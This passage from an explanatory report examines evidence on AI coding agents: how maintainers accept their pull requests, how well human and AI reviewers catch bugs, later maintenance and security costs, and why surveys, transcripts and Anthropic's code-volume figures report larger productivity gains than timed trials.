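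The revert rate can also fall while the number of bad changes rises. For example, if reverts go from two in 100 requests to three in 200, the rate drops from 2% to 1.5%. At the company, reverts per developer grew by an estimated factor of 1.4, but total requests grew more.

The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. Within a week of an AI-labelled request, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other requests. But the author was also about 5 points more likely to open a request for a new feature, so these developers were probably just busier. This is somewhat reassuring about bugs that surface quickly, but the check misses bugs that a colleague fixes, that appear in another repository, or that take longer than two weeks to find. Neither measure would reveal an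 undiscovered security hole or code that works now but will be awkward to change later.

The results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. They can't show that the human reading the company gave up had been unnecessary.

### Do maintainers accept agents' pull requests?

In public projects, agents submit work to maintainers who have not all agreed to a company target. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from 2025 in popular GitHub projects. Maintainers had merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and left the rest open. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, counted only closed requests in 489 popular Python projects, and their figures give a merge rate of 77%.

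The rates for individual agents differ much more, both from each other and between the two studies.

| Agent | Nachuma and Zibran: merged | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues: merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 90.0% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 69.4% |

Part of Copilot's gap arises because only the first study includes open pull requests, and Copilot had many of them. Acceptance rates also depend on how people use a product. The median time to a decision was under an hour for Codex requests and 13 hours for Copilot requests. The person who gave an agent the task may have read the result before the pull request was opened, and GitHub does not record that.

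Comparisons with human programmers need the same care. In five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines, maintainers merged 41% of agents' requests, almost all of them from Devin, and 80% of people's. At first sight the agent's code was only half as acceptable. But once someone other than the author had approved a request, agents and people did equally well, at 95% and 96%. The difference arose earlier:

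agents: 35% approved × 95% merged + 65% not approved × 12% merged = 41%

people: 53% approved × 96% merged + 47% not approved × 61% merged = 80%

More than half of the gap in merge rates between people and agents comes from pull requests that nobody else approved. People usually merged those themselves, whereas an agent had to wait for someone to do it. In one of the five repositories, colleagues approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, yet 152 were merged. Another project merged a deletion when a person submitted it but let the same deletion stall when it came from a bot account. A low merge rate can therefore reflect who is allowed to merge, or who cares enough to do it. The rest of the gap comes from a difference in approvals, which may well reflect the code.

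Rejected and abandoned pull requests still take up maintainers' time. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 requests closely, half merged and half not. In all 30 merged cases, a reviewer had given specific feedback and the agent had revised the code in response, so a person still had to work out what was wrong. Ten of the 30 unmerged requests failed over disagreements about design, which more commits could not settle.

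Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged requests from agents with 2,275 from people and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often or less often. The comparison includes only merged requests, so it can't show whether agents wrote equally sound code or maintainers rejected the worst of it during review.

### Public projects began to review more

Human review declined at the company as AI spread, but on GitHub it became more common for agents' pull requests. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected the pull request histories of 2,860 public projects with work by both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human requests, which stayed steady at about 14%.

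Merging slowed down too. The median agent-written pull request took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for human requests rose from about five hours to eight. Maintainers still merged agents' requests faster, but they seem to have become less willing to accept them with little scrutiny. They skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

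Whether this counts as more oversight depends on who counts as a reviewer. The table gives the average across projects over the whole period.

| Who reviewed the merged request | Agents' requests | People's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

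The share of agents' requests that had independent review depends on whether the person who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer. It is 65.5% if the agent is treated as the author and that person as an independent reviewer, but 25.4% if the agent is treated as a tool and that person was checking her own work. The share for people's requests is 48%. Somebody had to read the code in either case, so the distinction doesn't change the count of human time. It matters more for catching mistakes, since the person who wrote the instructions may have missed the same problem again when reviewing the code.

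Agarwal, Miller and colleagues also cite research by Yu and colleagues that found the opposite trend within individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less as they got used to agents' code. The two trends can both be real, since people may review more requests but review each one less carefully. Public projects and the company may differ because many projects started by merging agents' work unread and had room to become stricter, whereas the company started with people reviewing almost everything.

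Agents also do much of the public reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, in projects where people also contributed, 58% of the agents' reviewed pull requests had reviews only from other agents. The figure for people's pull requests was 53%, so automated review is spreading regardless of who writes the code. Some of what looks like human review is supervision of the agent as it writes. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to the agent, such as telling it what to change, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

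### Can AI reviewers do the checking?

The company could have lost human review without losing much protection if AI reviewers caught what people catch. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 pull requests from 98 public projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the other half afterwards. The AI reviewed each original change without knowing that it contained a bug, and it succeeded if one of its top five comments identified the bug.

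The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Each request cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 caught 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. It also caught 64% of the bugs they had missed, which is a strong reason to add an AI reviewer to a human one.

It isn't evidence that the AI is better than people, though. Human reviewers score exactly 50% on this benchmark because the researchers chose half the bugs from those that reviewers had found. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered.

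The AI's bug detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 requests from two large private code collections at one company. In public projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 23% in the private code. Finding the rest required knowledge of the project, other files or a test run. This is the kind of knowledge that METR's maintainers had and their AI tools lacked. Detection also fell as changes grew longer, which is a concern for the customer-support company, whose AI-written requests were longer than the rest.

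AI reviewers can also accept an author's description of the code without checking it. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because the code comment and the change description both stated what the code was supposed to do. When an agent writes the code, the comment and the description, the same mistake can appear in all three. The reviewers rarely checked by running code, which made up only about 8% of their steps.

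The benchmark counts bugs found but not false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per request, and someone has to decide which of them matter. In an earlier set of 2025 requests, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 98 that only bots had reviewed and that maintainers then closed without merging. In 60% of these, fewer than a third of the comments raised a substantial problem. The researchers blame this noise for the lower merge rate of requests reviewed only by bots, which was 45%, against 68% for those reviewed only by humans. But they didn't measure the noise in requests that were merged, and people may leave a request to the bots because they have already lost interest in it.

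Automated review comments don't necessarily save human time either. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems, but didn't help them find additional serious ones or finish faster. They also cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close. Both studies used older models, so newer AI reviewers may do better. For now, Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, which sells an AI reviewer, recommend skipping human review only for small, low-stakes changes.

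### Persisted, moved or skipped?

Review has remained a burden wherever people examine agents' code in detail. At the company, a typical reviewer commented on no more requests than before, and those requests waited longer. In public projects, maintainers went from merging agents' work unread to reviewing it about as often as human work. By early 2026, better agents had not made careful human review unnecessary or noticeably quicker.

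But the company merged far more code than its reviewers could have examined in that way. AI tools took over some of the checking, and some was probably skipped, since even the best AI reviewers still miss more than a quarter of known bugs in public code, and the tools the company used in 2025 and early 2026 were presumably weaker. The early studies were right that checking takes human time, but they are a poor guide to how much code a team will merge, because a team can decide to check less.

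None of these studies made the measurements needed to tell how much each explanation contributes. The first is the time people spend on each request, including reading the AI reviewer's comments. If that time has stayed level, the effort has persisted. A fall would mean that the work has either moved elsewhere or is no longer being done, and only data on later faults could distinguish the two.

A company could test whether automatic approval removes review costs or only delays them by randomly sending a person some of the changes it considers safe to approve automatically. It would then track the bugs, outages and security problems traced to each group over the following year. If serious faults were equally common in both groups, either machines had taken over the work of review or these changes had never needed it. If they were more common in the group without human review, the company had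 delayed part of the cost. Serious faults are rare, so the trial would need thousands of changes, but a company with this one's volume produces that many in a few months. A quicker test would have experts audit a random sample of changes that nobody had read, mixed with changes that colleagues had reviewed, without knowing which were which.

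## Does agent-written code cost more to maintain?

Code can pass review and still take a lot of work to fix or extend later. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites Boehm's estimate that maintenance makes up around 70% of the total cost of software. Suppose a feature takes 30 hours to write and 70 hours to maintain over its lifetime. If AI cuts the writing time by 20%, the team saves 6 hours. But if the AI's code takes 10% longer to maintain, the team loses 7 hours later, a net loss of one hour. A study that ended when the code was merged would find only the 20% saving in writing time.

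Neither the Copilot trials nor METR's followed the code after it was merged, so they missed later maintenance work, and both the early and recent gains could be too large. Output counts can also mislead because each repair adds a commit. A developer who merges ten changes and then three fixes for them looks more productive than one who got all ten right the first time. But if AI helps people write more tests, their code may be cheaper to maintain, and these studies would understate the gain.

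### Projects that adopted agents

Agarwal and colleagues, who found 36% more commits after projects adopted an agent, also checked the projects' code each month with SonarQube, a program that inspects source code without running it. They recorded the total number of warnings about possible bugs, security problems and poor style. They also recorded total cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, which rises with nested loops and conditions.

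The researchers divided the adopters by whether the project had already used an AI editor, which they detected from configuration files for Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf. The 36% figure is based on the agent-first projects, which never had such a file. The 117 editor-first projects had one before their first pull request from an agent, and the researchers compared them with 73 other projects that had a similar history of using AI editors. The intervals in the table were calculated from the paper's standard errors.

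| Average change after adoption | Agent-first (95% interval) | Editor-first (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% (+23% to +51%) | +3% (−14% to +23%) |
| Lines added | +77% (+44% to +116%) | −6% (−35% to +36%) |
| Warnings | +18% (+7% to +29%) | +19% (−5% to +49%) |
| Complexity | +35% (+20% to +51%) | +43% (+14% to +79%) |
| Density of comments | +4% (−1% to +10%) | +22% (+10% to +36%) |

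Agent-first projects added 216% more lines in the month of adoption and were still adding at least 49% more over the next six months. Editor-first projects made 16–28% more commits for about three months. By the sixth month, they were making about 35% fewer commits and adding 61% fewer lines than expected.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents bring lasting speed gains only to projects that had not already used an AI editor. The difference in speed gains between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups also differ in other ways. The median project that used an AI editor first had 740 pull requests, compared with 122 for the median project that started with agents. In the GitHub data that Demirer and colleagues studied, busy developers gained less from every tool. Some developers in the agent-first group had also probably used Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving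 a file that would show it.

The paper's summary reports a rise of about 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity, regardless of earlier AI use. These figures are close to the averages of the agent-first and editor-first columns, but only the rise in complexity is statistically significant in both. In agent-first projects, the increase in complexity grew from 21% in the month of adoption to about 49% five months later. In editor-first projects, complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so the agent can't have caused that difference. The AI editors may have caused it, or the comparison projects may have been a poor match. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences "concerning".

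### The earlier study of Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) had used much the same method on 806 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 comparison projects. Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and made it the default the following February, so the study covers both older editing features and an early interactive agent.

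The speed gain faded quickly. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, with no significant gain after that. Over the whole period, commits rose by only 3% (−6% to +12%). Warnings rose by 30% (18% to 44%) and complexity by 42% (27% to 57%), and both stayed high.

The researchers then tested whether worse code had caused the fade, using a model that relates a project's complexity in one month to the lines it adds in the next. They estimated that lines added are proportional to complexity raised to the power −0.72, so a project whose complexity doubles adds 39% fewer lines. (The paper gives 64.5%, which is the increase needed to return to the original level.) The 42% rise in complexity that followed Cursor's adoption would cut lines added by about 22%.

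The added complexity does slow development, but too little to explain why the speed gain disappeared. In the same model, complexity would have to reach about four times its old level to cancel Cursor's direct effect on speed. He et al. think many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Speed gains did persist in months when someone was still editing the Cursor configuration, but those months would probably have been busy anyway.

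### More code means more warnings

Warnings and complexity are totals for a whole project, so they rise as it grows. If a program goes from 10,000 lines and 100 warnings to 14,000 lines and 130 warnings, it has 30% more warnings but slightly fewer per line. Whether the team is worse off depends on how useful the extra 4,000 lines are. Since lines of code grow much faster than releases when developers adopt agents, some of the new code may need maintenance without helping users much.

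In the Cursor study, codebase growth explained most of the deterioration. When the researchers accounted for this growth more fully, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell from 42% to about 9% (3% to 16%). The code was therefore only a little harder to follow than the projects' size would predict.

Agarwal and colleagues report no equivalent test for agents. In their editor-first projects, complexity rose without a detectable rise in lines added. This hints that growth alone doesn't explain the added complexity, but the estimate for lines added is very imprecise.

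Warnings and complexity scores don't measure maintenance cost directly. A warning may be a false alarm, and complex code matters only if it slows someone down. The complexity score was also designed for code that people write, and the Cursor researchers doubt that it gives the right weight to patterns typical of AI-written code.

### Timing the next developer

A more direct test is to time other developers as they extend the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind from late 2024. First, 76 developers added a feature to a Java web application, 39 of them with AI. The researchers then randomly assigned new developers, nearly all professionals, to each extend one of these solutions without AI, and 75 finished.

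Those who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and the confidence interval ranged from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the group with AI-assisted code. Code quality scores were almost identical.

This is good evidence against a large penalty, because it measures the developer's time and the random assignment makes the comparison fair. But 38 minutes is over a fifth of 173, and in the example at the start of this section, a 10% penalty was enough to eliminate the saving. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect small or moderate effects.

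Developers made an already complicated method worse in 55% of the solutions built on AI-assisted code, compared with 31% of the other solutions. They also simplified such methods more often, in 20% of the solutions built on AI-assisted code compared with 9% of the others.

The result is only weak evidence about agents. Most participants with AI used Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. Developers with AI typically added 123 lines, compared with 166 for those without it, so the experiment hardly tested what happens when a tool produces far more code. It also covered only one added feature, so it can't show how problems build up over months of agent use.

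### How soon does merged code need changing?

Other researchers track agents' code after it is merged, partly in response to a report from the analytics company GitClear. GitClear examined code changes from 2020 to 2023 and reported that, as AI assistants spread, developers were revising or reverting more code within two weeks of writing it.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests in 215 projects until someone changed or deleted each line, or until the end of 2025. They report a hazard ratio of 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93), meaning that at any given moment an agent's line was 17% less likely to be changed or deleted than a human's line in the same project. This estimate weights every pull request equally. When every line is weighted equally instead, a few very large pull requests dominate and the difference is no longer statistically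 significant.

Their follow-up paper repeated the comparison in 88 ways. Code from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code almost never appeared to change sooner than human code. The result for Devin, which its maker offers mainly as an autonomous engineer, depended on the statistical method. Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of 22 analyses that treated lines as independent, but in only 3 of 22 that allowed for lines in the same project changing together. The second approach is sounder because one commit that reformats a file can change a thousand lines at once. Rahman and colleagues classify Copilot and Codex as supervised because a developer starts and reviews each task. But both can work unattended, so the results for the supervised group also bear on autonomous agents.

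Code that lasts can still be expensive to maintain. A line may survive because it works, because nobody uses it, or because developers are afraid to change it, while a useful line may change when the team adds a feature. The reason for a change is therefore better evidence of maintenance cost than its timing.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) examined another set of 182 projects and found that agent-written lines were changed or removed about as often as human-written lines (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). But bug fixes were 49% more frequent for agent-written lines, and people made more than half of the bug fixes. The increases in security fixes and reverts were not statistically significant.

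When Rahman and colleagues applied this design to their own data, the result for corrections depended on how they sorted commits by purpose. Such sorting can produce large errors. In their first study, they searched for the letters "auth" to find security work, but the search also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commits. This raised the apparent share of testing and security changes to agents' code from about 4% to 30%.

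*Who Finishes the Job?* counts only fixes that the researchers verified. Within 30 days, 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests needed a fix, compared with 2.6% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (1.10 to 2.39). According to Rahman and colleagues, the agent that wrote the code also made about 70% of the fixes to agents' work. Agents' code therefore needed about two more fixes per 100 merges within 30 days, and for many of these a person had to give instructions and review the result but not write code. Most repairs of this kind would not show up in the steady revert rate at the customer-support company.

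Agent-written code probably needs somewhat more early bug fixing than human-written code, but there is little sign that teams soon throw it away. However, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' merged changes introduced bugs no more often than people's.

### Security problems and the repair of old code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 302,579 AI-written commits in 6,299 projects, using automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit to see which problems it added or removed. About 9% of the commits added at least one problem. In one case, Devin passed a variable that it had never defined, which would crash the program when that line ran. A maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

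AI commits added 432,748 code smells, such as unused variables and error handlers that hide every error, and removed 439,817. But they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Many of these are risky patterns that may never be exploitable, such as building a file path from a value that a user could control. However, a single exploitable one can cost more than thousands of unused variables, so the slight net reduction in code smells doesn't offset the added security problems.

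Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems added by AI commits were still in the latest version of the code. The share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old, so problems that aren't fixed early may stay for a long time. Programmers also add security problems, but the study didn't compare AI commits with human ones, so it can't show whether programmers add fewer or fix them sooner.

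AI tools were already removing about as many code smells as they added, so we shouldn't assume that maintenance costs only grow, although some smells may have disappeared only because the code containing them was deleted. A better agent could simplify an old program with little human effort, reducing its warnings and complexity. Agarwal and colleagues' data run only to November 2025, about when the models improved sharply, so their estimates may already be too pessimistic for teams that use newer agents to simplify old code.

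### Who still understands the code?

The measures above also don't capture how well developers understand the code. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who built a game with an agent understood their own code less well. Borg and colleagues name "cognitive debt", the result of leaving more of the thinking to AI, as a risk for future research to examine. Their experiment couldn't detect it because everyone in the second phase inherited a stranger's code. In ordinary work, the maintainer is often the author and remembers why a strange-looking line is there, but if an agent wrote the line, there may be nobody who can explain it.

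In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down most on the kinds of tasks they knew best. If developers gradually lose that knowledge because they use agents, a later trial could find that AI saves more time partly because the same developers have become slower at working without AI.

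## Why do surveys, transcripts and AI laboratories report larger gains?

In METR's second experiment, returning developers worked 1.22 times as fast with AI, and new recruits 1.04 times as fast. A few months later, technical workers told METR that AI made them three times as fast, and Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. These figures measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. METR's experiments timed people on tasks they had listed before learning whether they could use AI. The larger figures measure how much faster people believe AI makes them, how much code they produce, or how long an agent's work would have taken by hand.

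### METR's survey

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students, about how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent thought that the same tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. METR asked three questions about value, including how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

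The third question was what fraction of the value respondents would have delivered without AI. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work should answer about half, but the answers to this question and the one about time differed noticeably. METR removed only 10 of its 359 respondents for giving inconsistent or impossible answers, so most were at least roughly consistent, though they still seem to have found it hard to put a number on value.

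Survey respondents estimated their value uplift at 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. They estimated it at 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Half the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and heavier users reported larger gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they answered more carefully because they knew about the 2025 gap between believed and measured gains, but they may also have overcorrected or done work that suits AI less. They also responded at a much higher rate than other people, so enthusiasts may have had less influence on their average.

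METR looked closely at seven people who reported a value uplift of at least 10 on two or more questions. It found public results of the work for two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things METR doubted agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this increased the quantity of work more than its value. The last two gave too little detail to judge.

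The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, which suggests that people find it very useful. But the answers varied enormously, and employers receive much of the value their employees create. METR proposes a stricter test in which some participants would actually lose access to AI for a month.

### How speed can exceed value

People with AI take on tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would take 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, that is four hours on the website. If AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken this long without AI:

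36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours

Her speed uplift is 156 ÷ 40, or 3.9. But without AI, she would have skipped the website and spent those four hours on research. If the website is worth as much to her as five hours of research, her week is worth 41 hours of research instead of 40, so her value uplift is only 1.025.

METR (2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them easy. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt, which cut months of work to minutes. He had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him compared with the effort. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks may partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

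To separate speed from value, METR distinguishes the tasks people did before AI (old tasks) from the tasks they choose once they have it (new tasks), and each set has its own speed uplift. In one example, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A pull request takes five hours by hand but one hour with AI, so her daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request to 4 of each. METR assumes that the value of her work is the square root of the product of these two quantities.

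| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on old tasks | 8 ÷ (4 + 0.8) | 1.67 |
| Value | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 |
| Speed on new tasks | (4 + 20) ÷ 8 | 3.00 |

Value uplift falls between the other two if the engineer divides her time well and doubling all her output doubles its value. With AI, she could do 1.67 times as much of her old mix of work, so she would switch to a new mix only if it was worth at least 1.67 times as much as the old one. Before AI, she could have done a third of the new mix in a day but chose the old mix instead, so the new mix can't be worth more than three times as much as the old one.

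This argument requires a developer to know how much AI speeds up each task, and the developers in METR's first trial did not know this. METR acknowledges that value uplift can fall outside the range when people misjudge the benefit or choose tasks for other reasons, such as learning a tool. It also thinks the task lists in its trials were somewhere between those developers would choose without AI and those they would choose with it, since the developers chose them when AI was already available.

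### Estimating savings from transcripts

Records of people's work with an agent avoid some of the problems of memory. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. For each person and day, it calculated:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. It was instructed to count failed requests, abandoned work and agent setup as zero. To estimate the time spent with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each one in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was using several agents.

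The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats them as a "soft upper bound" on the staff's overall uplift, partly because the model often overestimated how long the work would take by hand. In a check against 34 human estimates, the model was usually within a factor of two or three, but most of its errors were overestimates. It also tended to count a session as successful if the person ended it without complaining, and it couldn't detect whether a later session undid the work. When METR asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, all their answers were below the method's estimates.

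Cadillac tasks, which people wouldn't have done without AI, raise the factors further. One person looked back at eight pull requests and judged that they wouldn't have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated manual time. If the same share applied to someone who spent ten hours with Claude Code on work that would have taken 40 hours by hand, the factor would be 4, but only about 21 of the 40 hours would be work they would have done anyway. Their value uplift would be about 2.1 plus whatever the extra work was worth.

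The transcripts also leave out work that people do without AI. If someone uses AI to do 16 hours' worth of coding in four hours, then spends another four hours in meetings, the uplift is 4 for the coding but (16 + 4) ÷ 8, or 2.5, for the whole day.

METR's method also misses some of the time spent checking the agent's work. If a developer spends 40 minutes reading an agent's change before she types a reply, the method leaves out most of that time, as well as any time a colleague spends reviewing the change. But it also counts a short message as ten minutes of work even if it took only one. The bound is "soft" because someone could save more time with AI tools that the transcripts don't cover, though METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

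METR raises a related objection to Tamkin and McCrory's 2025 estimate that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and estimated that each use cut the time by 80%. But people choose which work to give Claude, so a translator may finish some paragraphs five times as fast without getting the same benefit on the rest of her translations.

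### OpenAI's Codex contributors

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a similar method on the public code of OpenAI's agent Codex. Three language models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to produce each merged pull request without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and divided it evenly among the days when the contributor made the commits. The table covers 41 core contributors and counts only days with some merged work.

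| Quarter | Days of work | At least 12 hours' work | At least 24 hours' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of manual work in a day, so the growing number of days above that limit is consistent with a growing benefit from AI. The 2.0% for early 2025 is only two days of work, so the comparison between the two spring quarters is shaky. The rise since late 2025 is clearer, and its timing fits the jump in GitHub activity after that period's model releases. But even in spring 2026, about three quarters of the days contained less than 12 hours' worth of work. Very productive days became more common, but the figures don't measure how much faster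 the average engineer became.

Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The models' estimates are also rough. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch had no record of actual manual times to check them against. Dating work by commits can make some days look impossibly productive. If an engineer works on a change for four days but commits it all on the last one, 30 hours of ordinary work can appear to have been done in one day.

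### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Daily output had stayed level from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

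Some of this code was for work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic had presumably not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

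In March, Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude many Cadillac tasks, which makes the estimate more informative than an answer to a simple question about speed. But the respondents were still judging their own output, and Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower.

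Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) also reports that reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision after companies adopted agents.

### Kwa's calculation

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would imply for a researcher's total output. Kwa assumes that each line is as useful as before and that AI helps with nothing except code. Researchers also divide their time in the way that produces the most research. The simplest version of the calculation is:

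research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa uses one half, roughly the median of the values that people told Kwa were reasonable. With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or 2.83.

This is more than Amdahl's law allows. If coding takes half the time, making it instant can at most double output. The law assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, but in Kwa's formula, code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher could code and run ten experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

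Kwa then varied *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, here between code and other research work.

| *σ* | Coding speed compared with before | Time now spent coding | Total research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column barely changes because two effects almost cancel. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so they must write code extremely fast to produce eight times as much. That leaves plenty of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they code nearly all day, so a smaller speedup is enough to produce the extra code. The effects nearly cancel only when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4.

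Kwa considers values of *σ* below 0.5 implausible because they would require such fast coding. But Demirer and colleagues found that a value of 0.25 best fitted a related trade-off between code and the effort of turning it into software. In Kwa's equations, that value would make coding about 270 times as fast as before. Either research is much more flexible than ordinary software development, or many of Anthropic's new lines of code are worth less than the old ones.

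The result depends much more on *β*. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, the factor would be 8^0.3, or 1.87, and at 70% it would be 4.29. Kwa acknowledges that *β* is very uncertain but keeps it at one half throughout.

AI probably also speeds up routine code more than important code. In one version of the calculation, AI makes low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, which gives an overall figure of 2.49. Other plausible mixes give 2.33 to 2.66, and Kwa settles on about 2.5.

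### The disagreement at METR

Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with this conclusion and that no other person checked the mathematics, although Claude did. The main dispute is over how much the new lines are worth, since AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who finished issues both with and without AI added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing by 1.83 reduces the estimate from 8 times as much code to 4.4 times, and the version of the calculation with low-stakes and high-stakes code then gives a research uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

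Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times by early 2026. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, so a switch from concise human code to wordier AI code can't explain most of the rise. Kwa accepts that padding could still have increased if people stopped reading the code so closely.

Some code may also do something new without helping research much. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming every dependency between a project's tasks and completely reworking a project's statistics for a single check. People may also write more code than is useful because working with agents is fun, which would violate the assumption that they divide their time well.

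Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, agrees an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one number. Rush suggests AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and perhaps half of it has very little value. That would leave 8 ÷ (1.5 × 2), or about 2.7 times as much useful code, and Kwa's simplest formula would then give a research uplift of only 1.6. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by measuring how much time its researchers spend coding and how much of the new code they use.

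### From researchers' output to progress in AI

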